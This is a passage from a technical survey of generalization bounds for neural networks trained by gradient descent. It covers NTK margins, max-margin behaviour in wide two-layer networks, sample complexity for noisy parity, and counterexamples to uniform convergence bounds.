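The weak point is the assumption that λ₀ is positive. It holds whenever no two training inputs are parallel, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* that λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. The required width is polynomial in n and 1/λ₀. In Arora and colleagues' theorem on training speed, the width grows at least as fast as n⁷, which is 10²¹ for a thousand examples.

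### A margin on the initial features

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replaced the condition on λ₀ with a margin. They assume that there is a function v, which assigns to each possible starting weight vector z a vector v(z) of length at most 1, such that

y · E[v(z)·x if z·x > 0, and 0 otherwise] ≥ γ

for every example (x, y) that the distribution can produce. The expectation is over a Gaussian z. We can think of v as telling each neuron which way to move, given where it starts. The number γ is the NTK margin. It is at most 1/2, because a random neuron is active on any given input half of the time.

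In *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe separability by the NTK features as a weaker condition than a positive λ₀. If H is invertible, the features can fit every possible labelling of the training set, whereas a positive margin only requires them to separate the actual labels.

The size of γ depends on the data. If a linear classifier separates the distribution with margin γ₀, every neuron can move in the direction of that classifier, which gives γ = γ₀/2. With random labels, the averaging argument from the background section limits γ to 1/√(2n) in expectation.

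Ji and Telgarsky also analyse the "noisy 2-XOR" data, which no linear classifier can separate. Exactly one of the first two coordinates is non-zero, and the label is +1 if it is the first and −1 if it is the second. The label does not depend on the sign of that coordinate or on the other d − 2 coordinates, which are random signs (all scaled so that the input has length 1). A neuron with aⱼ = 1 moves outwards along the first axis if it starts closer to that axis than to the second, and inwards along the second axis if it starts closer to the second. Neurons with aⱼ = −1 move in the opposite directions. These movements give γ ≥ 1/(60d).

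### From the NTK margin to test error

Ji and Telgarsky train with the logistic loss. For a target training loss ε, let

D = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ.

If the width is at least 4096D²/γ⁶ and the step size η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ some network among the first 2D²/(ηε) steps, the one with the lowest training loss, satisfies

test error ≤ 2ε + 4D/(γ√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

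The proof has four steps. We write L̄ for the average logistic loss on the training set.

1. There is a good reference point near the start. Let W* be the network in which each neuron has moved by D aⱼv(wⱼ(0))/√m, a total distance of at most D. In the linear approximation, this move adds about γD or more to y f on every example. The initial outputs are no larger than √(2 ln(4n/δ)), so D is large enough to outweigh them and bring the loss of W* down to ε/4.
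2. The loss is nearly convex. With the output weights fixed, the network is homogeneous of order 1 in W, so f(W; x) equals ∇f(W; x)·W exactly. Each step of gradient descent is therefore the step it would take on a linear classifier whose features are the current gradients. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, and this gives

   ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − η L̄(W(t)) + 2η L̄ₜ(W*),

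   where L̄ₜ(W*) is the loss of W* on the features of step t.
3. The iterates stay close. While few neurons have switched, the features of step t resemble the initial ones and L̄ₜ(W*) stays below ε/4. Adding up the inequality then keeps W(t) within √2·D of W*. Every gradient step also makes progress in the direction from W(0) to W*, and because this progress is limited, the steps have a total length of at most 4D/γ. No neuron moves more than 4D/(γ√m), which in a wide network is too little to switch many of them. The condition at the start of this step therefore holds throughout, and the average training loss over the run is at most ε.
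4. The neighbourhood has low complexity. Networks whose neurons all lie within ρ of their starting points have Rademacher complexity at most ρ√(m/n). For ρ = 4D/(γ√m) the width cancels, leaving 4D/(γ√n). The rest of the argument follows the one for linear classifiers, with the function 1/(1 + exp(y f)) in place of the ramp loss.

This proof uses the margin γ that some set of weights attains on the features at initialisation, not the margin of the trained network. As in Shamir's proof for linear classifiers, gradient descent only has to reach a low training loss while staying close to its starting point. It does not have to approach a max-margin classifier, or even a KKT point.

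The theorem also addresses a gap in the results on homogeneous networks, which assume that training has already fitted the data. If we choose ε below (ln 2)/n, the total loss falls below Lyu and Li's threshold for the logistic loss. This choice is cheap, because the required width depends on ε only through ln²(1/ε). (For ReLU networks Lyu and Li's theorem covers gradient flow, but Ji and Telgarsky allow steps as small as we like, so the two results should fit together.)

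The required width depends only logarithmically on n, but it grows like 1/γ⁸, up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the main term of the bound is 1.8 with 100 million examples, so the bound is vacuous. With 10 billion examples, the whole bound is 0.29, and the theorem requires about 9 × 10¹⁴ neurons.

For this kind of proof, the width must depend on γ to some extent. On the noisy 2-XOR data with d ≥ 20, Ji and Telgarsky consider four inputs that differ only in their first two coordinates. If the network has at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons, then with probability 1/2 no weights on the initial gradient features can separate these four inputs. Since 1/γ is at most of order d here, the width must be at least of order 1/√γ. This lower bound is far below 1/γ⁸, and a narrower network might still learn the task if its weights move far from their initial values.

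### Faster rates and deeper networks

The dependence on n in this bound can be improved. For stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step, Ji and Telgarsky obtained an average test error of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for linear classifiers implies that no general bound in terms of the margin can have a better rate.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the same rate for full gradient descent on shallow ReLU networks in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*. They saw that the fourth step above is looser than necessary. If every neuron can move by 4D/(γ√m), the whole network can move by 4D/γ, although the third step shows that it stays within a distance of order D. They therefore apply the limit on each neuron's movement only to the few neurons that might switch. The rest of the network is almost linear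 in its weights, so the limit on the total distance is enough, and the complexity drops from order 1/(γ²√n) to 1/(γ√n). A uniform convergence theorem for low training loss, of the kind Schliserman and Koren used for linear classifiers, then effectively squares this complexity.

Earlier work had used algorithmic stability to prove a bound of order 1/(γ²n) for shallow networks with smooth activations, but the bound holds only in expectation. The proof controls the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and for a ReLU network these derivatives do not exist everywhere.

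In a deep network f(W; x) no longer equals ∇f(W; x)·W, so the second step of the proof holds only approximately. Li and colleagues show that for weights within r of the start, the error is at most of order

L^(8/3) r^(4/3)/m^(1/6),

where L is the number of trained layers. The reference point is at a distance of order 1/γ. Setting r = 1/γ, we need m to be at least of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ to keep the error below a constant.

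The other difficulty is bounding how much a small change in the weights can alter the output. Bounding it layer by layer gives a factor that grows exponentially with depth, as in the 2025 result of Taheri and colleagues for smooth activations. Li and colleagues avoid this by first proving a bound of order L² on a fine grid of inputs and then extending it to all inputs. The number of grid points grows exponentially with L, but only its logarithm affects the required width.

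The table compares these results with Chen and colleagues' 2021 result for deep ReLU networks. It follows Li and colleagues' comparison and leaves out logarithms. The last two columns use γ = 0.1, L = 3 for deep networks, and 1 for all unspecified constants.

| Result | Network | Bound | Width | Examples needed for a bound below 1 | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | shallow ReLU | 1/(γ²√n) | 1/γ⁸ | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
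| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU | L^(3/2)/(γ√n) | L²²/γ⁸ | 2,700 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Taheri and colleagues | deep, smooth | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) | 1/γ^(6L+4) | depends on the constant in the exponent | 10²² |
| Lei and colleagues | shallow ReLU | 1/(γ²n) | 1/γ⁸ | 100 | 10⁸ |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU | L⁶/(γ²n) | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | 73,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

These figures are optimistic. Ji and Telgarsky's explicit formula, with its constants and logarithms, asked for millions of times as many neurons as their row suggests. The widths in the table are also those that guarantee a low training loss, and for deep networks the bounds on test performance need more:

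- Li and colleagues' theorem requires a further factor of n³d. With 73,000 examples and the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image, the width becomes about 10³³.
- Chen and colleagues' bound has a second term, L^(11/3)/(m^(1/6)γ^(4/3)), which equals 1 at exactly the width in the table. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a million times as many neurons.

By comparison, the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 had about 1.6 million parameters in total.

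Li and colleagues' expression decreases faster in n, but because of its factor L⁶, it falls below that of Chen and colleagues only when n exceeds L⁹/γ², which is about two million examples for L = 3 and γ = 0.1. Whether deep ReLU networks can achieve the 1/n rate with a width only logarithmic in n remains open.

Li and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with 128 neurons on the noisy 2-XOR data. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, which has the form 1/(γ²n) because γ is of order 1/d. In one experiment d was 6, for which the guaranteed γ is 1/360 and 1/γ⁸ is about 3 × 10²⁰. So the predicted scaling can appear at widths far below those in the theorem. However, the distribution has only 64 different inputs when d = 6. The experiment also does not show whether the networks stayed close to their initial features.

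The same proof strategy works for other architectures. Wang and colleagues applied it to two-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate one-variable function for each connection. They obtained an expected test loss of order 1/(γ⁴n) at a width logarithmic in n. They also studied a version of gradient descent that adds noise to protect the privacy of individual training examples. Too much width hurts in this version, and their guarantee holds only if the width stays close to logarithmic.

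### The kernel at the end of training

Late in training, the weights are far from their starting point and the initial kernel no longer describes the network. By the result of Lyu and Li mentioned earlier, the limit is instead a max-margin classifier for the kernel of gradients at the limit itself. If θ is the limiting direction, suitably rescaled, it solves the support vector machine problem

minimise ½‖u‖² subject to yᵢ u·∇f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

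For ReLU networks, this holds with a suitable choice of gradient at the kinks. The proof relies on the gradients in this problem being fixed vectors. The problem is therefore convex, and its KKT conditions follow from those of the original margin problem. By Euler's identity, θ also satisfies the constraints after rescaling.

The limit can have this optimality property without having the largest possible normalised margin. In the two-neuron example of Vardi and colleagues, the second neuron vanishes in the limit and the normalised margin is only about half of the maximum. All gradients for that neuron are then zero, so the kernel has no features that could use it. The limit is still the max-margin classifier on the remaining features.

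The result also doesn't bound test error by itself, because these features, unlike those at initialisation, depend on the training labels. For example, if training produced a single feature equal to yᵢ on each training input and to a random sign on every other input, the margin and the feature length would both be 1. For n = 10,000, the main term 2R/(γ√n) would then be 0.02, but the test error would be one half.

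To allow for features that depend on the labels, we could bound the complexity of all the networks that training might produce, which leads back to the norm-based bounds. We could also learn the features on one half of the data and fit a max-margin classifier on the other half. The linear bound would then hold for this two-stage procedure, but not for ordinary gradient descent.

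## Wide two-layer networks: maximum margin over functions

The kernel of gradients at the end of training gives no bound on test error, because its features depend on the training labels. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring the margin over a class of functions fixed before training, which contains every function that two-layer networks of a given norm and any width can compute. If gradient flow on an infinitely wide network converges, its limit has the largest margin in this class. The class has low complexity, and its largest margin can remain useful in high dimension if the labels depend on only a few directions. The result therefore combines all three premises for a network that learns its own features, but under strong assumptions.

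### A network as a distribution over neurons

Consider the network

f(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ max(0, aⱼ·x̃),

where x̃ is the input with a constant 1 appended, which allows for biases. Gradient flow trains both aⱼ and bⱼ. Neuron j has the parameter vector wⱼ = (aⱼ, bⱼ), and doubling wⱼ multiplies the neuron's output by 4.

The order of the neurons does not matter, so we can describe the network by how its neurons are distributed in parameter space. A network of width m corresponds to m points of equal weight. At infinite width the distribution can be anything, including the Gaussian from which the initial weights are drawn. The network's output is an average over this distribution, so it is linear in the distribution even though each neuron is nonlinear in its own parameters. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in the distribution.

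Homogeneity simplifies the description further. A neuron of length ‖w‖ contributes ‖w‖² times as much as the neuron of length 1 in the same direction θ. The output depends only on how much squared length, or mass, lies in each direction. If the measure ν records this mass and φ(θ; x) is the output of the unit neuron, then

f(x) = ∫ φ(θ; x) dν(θ).

The total mass is the average squared length of the neurons. Dividing the margin by it gives the same normalised margin as before, with L = 2, because the factor 1/m cancels.

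Several measures can produce the same function, and the function's variation norm is the smallest total mass among them. For a ReLU neuron whose weights (a, b) have length 1, the product |b|‖a‖ is at most 1/2, reached when ‖a‖ = |b| = 1/√2. A sum Σ cⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x̃) with unit vectors uⱼ therefore has variation norm at most 2Σ|cⱼ|. Let γ₁ be the largest margin among functions of variation norm at most 1.

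A network with n hidden neurons can attain γ₁, because some optimal measure uses at most n directions. Infinite width does not raise the largest margin further, but it helps gradient flow reach it.

### Why gradient flow reaches the largest margin

The proof follows the influence of each training example. For the exponential loss, example i has the share pᵢ = exp(−qᵢ)/Σ exp(−qₖ) of the total loss. Define

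J(θ) = Σ pᵢ yᵢ φ(θ; xᵢ),

which measures how much a unit of mass in direction θ helps on the examples that currently matter most.

1. Chizat and Bach assume that the shares pᵢ converge, so J approaches a fixed function. Its maximum M is positive, because every neuron has a counterpart with the opposite output.
2. With time suitably rescaled, the mass in direction θ grows at the rate 4J(θ), while the neurons also turn towards directions with larger J. The initial distribution covers every direction, so some mass always lies near the maximum of J. This mass grows exponentially, and the training loss goes to zero.
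3. Mass in worse directions grows exponentially more slowly. Its share of the total vanishes, so in the limit all the mass lies where J = M.
4. As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margin dominate the gradient, just as for linear classifiers. The share pᵢ of every other example tends to zero.

If a function f has variation norm at most 1, its margin is at most the weighted average Σ pᵢyᵢf(xᵢ). This average is the integral of J over f's measure, so it is at most M. Both inequalities are equalities for the limit of gradient flow, so its margin is M, the largest in the class.

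The two-neuron example of Vardi and colleagues shows why the initial distribution has to cover every direction. Gradient flow could end there with a single neuron along (0, 1) that fits both (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). Each example then has a share of ½, and J is 0.125 for this neuron but 0.26 for a neuron along (1, ¼). Any mass near the second direction, however small, therefore grows exponentially faster and comes to dominate. By symmetry, the same happens along (−1, ¼). The normalised margin can then rise from 0.125 to 0.26, which is the maximum for any width.

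If all the neurons start with the same parameters, they stay identical, and the network can do no better than a single neuron, however wide it is.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network. Chizat and Bach also prove that the normalised margin of a finite network approaches γ₁ as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order. Over any fixed period, a wide enough network closely follows the infinite one, but the available error estimates grow exponentially with time, so they give no useful estimate of the width needed for long training.

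Convergence of the shares pᵢ and of the distribution of directions is also an assumption. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, notes that convergence of the pᵢ is open even for linear classifiers in general settings. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved that if the flow converges to a finite limit, this limit minimises the loss globally, but their theorem does not apply here because the weights grow without bound. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends that kind of theorem to some smooth, non-homogeneous activations, but still assumes convergence.

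The third restriction is that a neuron's output must be differentiable in its parameters, with a Lipschitz gradient, which excludes ReLU activations but allows squared ReLU. Chizat and Bach give a version for ReLU that assumes the inputs have a continuous density, each neuron starts with ‖a‖ = |b|, and J and its gradient converge uniformly. They call the last assumption "arguably too strong". It can fail if finitely many inputs carry all the weight in the limit, as support vectors do for an ordinary training set.

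The theorem doesn't bound the running time. Chizat and Bach obtain such a bound only when training changes the neurons' lengths and leaves their directions fixed. Each gradient step then multiplies a neuron's mass by a factor that depends on J. This is nearly mirror ascent, a standard method for maximising concave functions, and its known guarantees apply. With steps proportional to 1/√t, the best margin found in t steps falls short of the largest margin for those directions by at most order (ln t)/√t. But the fixed directions must cover the sphere finely enough to include good ones, which can require a number of neurons exponential in the dimension.

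### Training only the output layer

If we draw the hidden weights at random and train only the output weights, the network is a linear classifier on fixed random features, and gradient descent converges to its max-margin classifier. As the width grows, this classifier becomes the support vector machine for a fixed kernel. Chizat and Bach prove that the gap between the current margin and the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, even if the step sizes do not go to zero.

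The two ways of training favour different functions because they limit different measures of the weights' size. Training both layers limits the total weight on the neurons, which doesn't increase when the weight is concentrated on a few useful neurons. Training only the output layer limits the root mean square of the weights over all the random neurons. Spreading a total weight of 1 evenly over a fraction q of them requires a weight of 1/q on each, so the root mean square is 1/√q, which grows as q shrinks.

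For 15-dimensional inputs with the bias coordinate added, only about 3.5 in a million random directions lie within 30 degrees of a given direction. Concentrating the weight on those directions gives a root mean square of about 530, whereas the variation norm of the same function is at most 2. Other weights may represent this function with a smaller root mean square, but the kernel cannot move neurons towards the useful direction.

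### From the margin to test error

The class of functions with variation norm at most 1 is hardly richer than a single neuron. For given random signs, the correlation with the signs is linear in ν, so the best function puts all its mass on one neuron. If x̃ has length at most R, the Rademacher complexity is at most R/√n. By the same steps as for linear classifiers, with a margin γ₁ fixed in advance,

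test error ≤ 2R/(γ₁√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Width does not appear in this bound. What remains is premise 3: on which data is γ₁ large?

Chizat and Bach answer with the projected distance between the classes. For a given r, choose the r-dimensional subspace in which the two classes lie farthest apart after orthogonal projection, and let Δ be the smallest distance there between two inputs with different labels. If inputs have length at most R and every sample has a projected distance of at least Δ, the main term of their bound is

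(C/√n) · (R/Δ)^((r+3)/(2−ε)),

where ε is any number between 0 and 1 and C depends only on r and ε. The theorem also requires Δ to lie below a constant that depends on r. As printed, it has the condition on the sample reversed, with a distance of at most Δ, but the proof needs at least Δ, since a larger distance permits a larger margin.

The proof constructs a function that equals 2 on one class and −2 on the other, changes no faster than 4/Δ per unit of distance, and depends only on the r projected coordinates. Two-layer networks can approximate this function to within 1, with a norm that grows as the same power of R/Δ that appears in the bound. Adding irrelevant coordinates does not increase the variation norm, so the exponent depends on r. For the kernel classifier, the same argument works only with r = d.

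In Chizat and Bach's experiments, the first two coordinates of the data lie in one of k² disks on a square grid. Each disk gets a random label, and the remaining coordinates are uniform noise between −½ and ½. For k = 3 and d = 15, their estimates R ≤ √d and Δ ≥ 1/8 give R/Δ of about 31. Ignoring C and ε, the exponent of R/Δ is 5/2 for the network and 9 for the kernel. With n = 256, the main term is about 330 for the network and 1.6 × 10¹² for the kernel. Both are vacuous, but the network's term grows only like d^(5/4), so doubling the dimension multiplies it by 2.4.

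Estimating the margin directly improves the bound, but not enough. A function of variation norm 1 changes by at most half the distance between two inputs, and neighbouring disks are 1/8 apart, so no such function can have a margin above 1/32 on the whole distribution. Even with a margin of 1/32, the main term 2R/(γ₁√n) is 8.7 at n = 256 and falls to one half only at about 78,000 examples.

### Experiments on clustered data

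Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on these data, with k = 3. They compared training both layers with training only the output layer, averaging the test error over 20 runs. Training both layers gave lower test error both when they varied n at d = 15 and when they varied d at n = 256. This advantage appears at sample sizes where both bounds are vacuous. In two dimensions, as expected, the decision boundaries were made of straight pieces when both layers were trained and were smooth when only the output layer was.

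Another two-dimensional run connects this theory with the neural tangent kernel. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 40, and the step size was small. At first the network stayed close to its linear approximation, and its decision boundary approached that of the max-margin classifier for the initial tangent kernel. With further training, the network moved away from this classifier and approached the max-margin function for the variation norm. Which of the two solutions describes the trained network therefore depends on the initial scale and on when training stops.

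Wei and colleagues saw a related effect of the initial scale. They trained two-layer networks with large initial weights on 200 examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a network with 10 hidden neurons. Without a penalty on the weights, the networks fitted the data within 50 steps, and few neurons switched on or off at any example even after 20,000 steps. With a small penalty, the networks moved farther from their starting point and reached larger margins and lower test error than the unpenalised networks did in that time.

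### A noisy parity problem: order d against order d²

Wei and colleagues also proved that learning features can reduce the number of examples needed. They used the noisy 2-XOR data from the discussion of the NTK margin, where the label depends only on the first two of d coordinates. Here we leave the inputs unscaled, so each noise coordinate is ±1 and each input has length √(d − 1).

Four neurons solve the problem. The function

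max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

equals the label on every input. Its variation norm is at most 8, so the normalised margin is at least 1/8 in any dimension. The main term of the margin bound is then at most 16√(d/n). Since a weak penalty leads to nearly the largest margin, Wei and colleagues can prove an error bound of this order for the global minimiser of the penalised logistic loss.

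For the tangent kernel, they prove that with n ≤ d² examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − d⁻⁵ that every function built from kernel values at the training inputs, whatever its coefficients, has a test error above some positive constant. For d = 10,000 and n = 100 million, our bound on the network's test error is 16%, while the error of any such kernel classifier stays above that constant.

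Wei and colleagues prove this by showing that with so few examples, any kernel classifier must rely heavily on random features unrelated to the first two coordinates. Together, these features can fit the training labels, but they add noise to predictions on new inputs. A small kernel margin would not have been enough for the proof, because it gives only a poor upper bound on the error, which does not imply that the error is high.

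The comparison is between two solutions, and finding the network's solution is a separate problem. Wei and colleagues prove a polynomial-time guarantee for a noisy form of training that constantly replaces a tiny fraction of the neurons with new random ones. The new neurons keep some mass in every direction, so the proof does not have to assume that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach leave the training unmodified but have to assume convergence.

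### Gradient descent at finite width

Telgarsky studies a parity problem in which every coordinate is ±1/√d and the product of two coordinates determines the label. The NTK margin is at least 1/(50d), while some combination of unit neurons with total weight 1 has margin 1/√(8d). Bounds of order 1/(γ²n) thus require order d² examples with the NTK margin and order d with the margin of the neuron combination.

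One of the theorems covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step. If the width is at least

(64 ln(t/δ)/γ)²,

where γ is now the NTK margin, and the step size lies in a suitable range, then with probability at least 1 − 7δ the best network in t steps has test error at most

8 ln(1/δ)/t + 2560/(γ²t).

The required width grows like 1/γ², whereas Ji and Telgarsky's earlier proof needed 1/γ⁸. The new proof allows the weights to move a distance of order √m, far beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. The guarantee still depends on the NTK margin, so it requires order d² examples to learn parity, which is no better than a kernel method.

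The constants are also large. For d = 20, the problem has only about a million different inputs, but the theorem requires about 26 billion examples, and 3 × 10¹² neurons for δ = 0.01, to guarantee a test error of at most 10%.

Telgarsky's result for gradient flow gives an explicit lower bound on the smoothed margin, which Lyu and Li's theorem does not. At a width of order (ln n)²/γ², the normalised smoothed margin eventually reaches γ²/4096 and stays at least that large. The unnormalised margin rises by at least γ√m/4 for each unit of distance the weights travel, so over a distance of order γ√m it gains order γ²m. Dividing by the squared norm of the weights, which is of order m, gives a normalised margin of order γ². This bound is large enough to show that gradient flow avoids some bad KKT points. On certain data sets with two narrow groups of positive examples pointing in very different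 directions, a single linear function is a KKT point, but gradient flow on a wide enough network ends with a larger margin.

Telgarsky reaches order d examples without assuming convergence by fixing the direction of each hidden neuron and training only its length and output weight. Gradient flow then attains at least a quarter of the largest margin. The required width is at least 2(4/γ)^d ln(r/δ), where γ is now this largest margin and r is the number of neurons in a reference network that attains it. For parity with d = 20 and δ = 0.01, that is more than 10³⁵ neurons. In a simulation with 64 examples in 20 dimensions, the neurons turned less in a network of width 256 than in one of width 16, which makes fixed directions a little more plausible for wide networks. Another theorem lets the neurons turn freely, but it also needs exponential width and applies only to data in tight, extremely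 well-separated groups.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) removed most of these restrictions for the parity of two coordinates. Glasgow trains both layers of a ReLU network together on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at each step. With order d examples, up to powers of ln d, the expected loss on new data tends to zero as d grows. The width can range from a power of ln d to a power of d.

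Glasgow's proof divides training into two phases:

1. While the network's output is close to zero, all examples have nearly equal weight in the gradient and most neurons evolve independently. In a sufficient fraction of them, the component along the useful directions grows exponentially.
2. Once these neurons dominate the output, their larger output weights make their hidden weights grow faster, and the reverse. This feedback keeps them ahead of neurons that carry mostly noise.

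Training starts near a saddle point of the loss, and the time needed to leave it grows with d. The usual infinite-width approximation is accurate only for a constant time, so Glasgow has to analyse the finite network directly. The proof does not show that the margin reaches its maximum. As with Shamir's bound for linear classifiers, test error becomes low long before the limit.

The table compares these results for parity-type problems, following Telgarsky's own comparison and omitting constants and logarithmic factors. It includes a two-phase method by Barak and colleagues (2022), which first finds the relevant coordinates with one large gradient step and then trains only the output layer.

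| Result | Training | Width | Examples for test error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | stochastic gradient descent | d⁸ | d²/ε |
| Telgarsky | stochastic gradient descent | d² | d²/ε |
| Barak and colleagues | two phases | constant | d⁴/ε² |
| Wei and colleagues | gradient flow with new random neurons | infinite | d/ε |
| Chizat and Bach | gradient flow, convergence assumed | infinite | d/ε |
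| Telgarsky | gradient flow, fixed directions | at least exponential in d | d/ε |
| Glasgow | stochastic gradient descent in batches | between powers of ln d and of d | d, for an error that vanishes as d grows |

The entries d/ε combine the largest margin with a bound that falls like 1/n. Wei and colleagues' own bound, √(d/n), would give d/ε².

For parities of more than two coordinates, the advantage over kernels can be larger. A kernel method needs order dᵏ examples when the label is the product of k coordinates. *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Suzuki et al., 2023) shows that gradient descent with added noise can learn such parities from a number of examples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent that does not depend on k. However, Wei and colleagues point out that this kind of noisy training can take time exponential in the dimension to converge in the worst case.

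## Bounds that need a nearly maximal margin

The margin bounds above weaken gradually as the margin shrinks, so a classifier with four fifths of the largest margin gets a slightly worse guarantee than the max-margin classifier. On some data, however, every classifier with close to the largest margin has almost no test error, while one with four fifths of it can be no better than guessing. The first example of this kind came from a broader result about uniform convergence.

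### A classifier that memorises noise and still generalises

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a linear problem whose inputs have two parts. The first part reveals the label y because it equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, which carry no information about y. The algorithm starts from zero weights and, for each example, takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y w·x, which gives w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

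Let n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The signal contributes 4 to y w·x on every input. On a training example, the example's own noise contributes its squared length, about 32, and the noise of the other 999 examples adds a random amount of about ±1, for a total of about 36. On a new example, the total is 4 ± 1, which is negative about 0.004% of the time. The classifier has memorised the training noise, but this hardly affects its predictions on new inputs.

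If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, y w·x becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every modified example wrong. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the modified training set S′ is just as likely to occur as the original set S.

Two-sided uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, fail for this reason. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class of classifiers that could be useful. They choose a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, where δ ≤ 1/4, and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on those sets. The bound must hold for every classifier in the class on every training set in the collection.

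1. A random S lies in the collection with probability at least 3/4, and so does S′. Both lie in it with probability at least 1/2.
2. For nearly all S, the trained classifier has test error at most ε and misclassifies all of S′.
3. The bound must therefore cover a classifier whose test error is at most ε and whose error on S′ is 1, so it cannot be below 1 − ε.

The bound is vacuous even though every classifier in the class may have test error below ε. For fixed ε and δ, the theorem requires D to be at least of order n ln n. The theorem also holds for the ramp loss, which we used to derive the margin bound for linear classifiers.

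Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training example to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives an equally likely data set. The network misclassified all of these examples. Its decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres, but around each training point it bulged far enough to include the nearest point of the other sphere.

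### The best mixture of signal and memorised noise

In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow and colleagues proved a margin bound for almost the same linear data. Each input is x = yμ + ξ, where μ is a fixed unit vector and ξ has length σ√(d−1) and a random direction perpendicular to μ. The results depend mainly on the ratio

κ = n/(dσ²).

Nagarajan and Kolter's construction has κ = 1/8 after rescaling. We compare three weight vectors of length 1 in an example with n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 0.002, which gives κ = 0.5.

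The signal direction μ has margin 1 and makes no errors. The memorising direction is Σ yᵢξᵢ, rescaled to length 1. Its output on each training example is about √(dσ²/n) = 1/√κ = 1.41 times the label, and a slight adjustment of the weights makes these outputs equal, so its margin is larger than the signal direction's. However, its output on a new example is unrelated to the label, so it is wrong half the time.

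A mixture with weight α on the signal direction and β on the memorising direction, where α² + β² = 1, has margin α + 1.41β. The margin is largest at α = 0.58 and β = 0.82, where it equals 1.73, or √(1 + 1/κ) in general. Memorised noise contributes two thirds of this margin. On a new example, the signal still contributes 0.58 but the memorised noise contributes only about ±0.04, so we calculate a test error of about 10⁻⁵⁶.

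The memorising direction alone reaches 82% of the largest margin. Any classifier with a larger margin must have a positive signal component. If this component is a, the margin is at most a + 1.41√(1 − a²), so we can calculate the smallest a that allows a given margin and, from that, the highest possible test error.

| Share of the largest margin | Smallest signal component | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|
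| 95% | 0.29 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.01% |
| 85% | 0.06 | 9% |
| 82% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | −0.11 | 99% |

We would also expect the memorising margin with random labels, for which the averaging argument from the background section limits the margin to R/√n, or 1.41 in this example. The true labels raise the largest attainable margin by only 22%, and a classifier has to achieve part of this increase before its margin gives any information about test error.

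The linear theorem of Glasgow and colleagues covers every κ > 0. If d/n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ⁿ, every classifier with at least (1 − ε) times the largest margin has test error at most

exp(−n/(36dσ⁴)) + exp(−n/8).

For our numbers this formula gives 0.1%, or 0.2% with a factor of 2 from the proof. The permitted shortfall ε is proportional to the smaller of κ and 1/κ, and the required d/n to the larger of κ² and 1/κ². The paper does not specify the constants, but we can partly reconstruct them from the proof. For κ = 0.5 the proof allows a shortfall of about 0.2%, although by our calculation 10% is harmless. It also requires d/n to be more than 100,000, whereas ours is 1,000.

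### Training on flipped signals

When κ < 1, memorised noise contributes more than half of the largest margin. Glasgow and colleagues use this to also rule out one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the test error can exceed the training error.

Take a training set S and reverse the signal in every example, so that yμ + ξ becomes −yμ + ξ with the same label. The result is a typical training set for the opposite problem, in which the signal direction is −μ. The max-margin classifier for this flipped set is −0.58 times the signal direction plus 0.82 times the memorising direction. On the original examples in S, it has

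y w·x = −0.58 + 1.15 = 0.58,

so it classifies all of S correctly. On new examples from the original problem y w·x is −0.58 ± 0.04, so it gets nearly all of them wrong. Its training error is 0 and its test error is almost 1.

A uniform convergence bound must be vacuous if its hypothesis class includes this classifier. To exclude it, we would need a class that works for signal direction μ but not for −μ. Glasgow and colleagues therefore require the class to contain the algorithm's output with probability at least 3/4 for both directions. This is a stronger assumption than Nagarajan and Kolter made, since they considered a single distribution, but it seems reasonable because someone proving a bound would not usually know the signal direction in advance.

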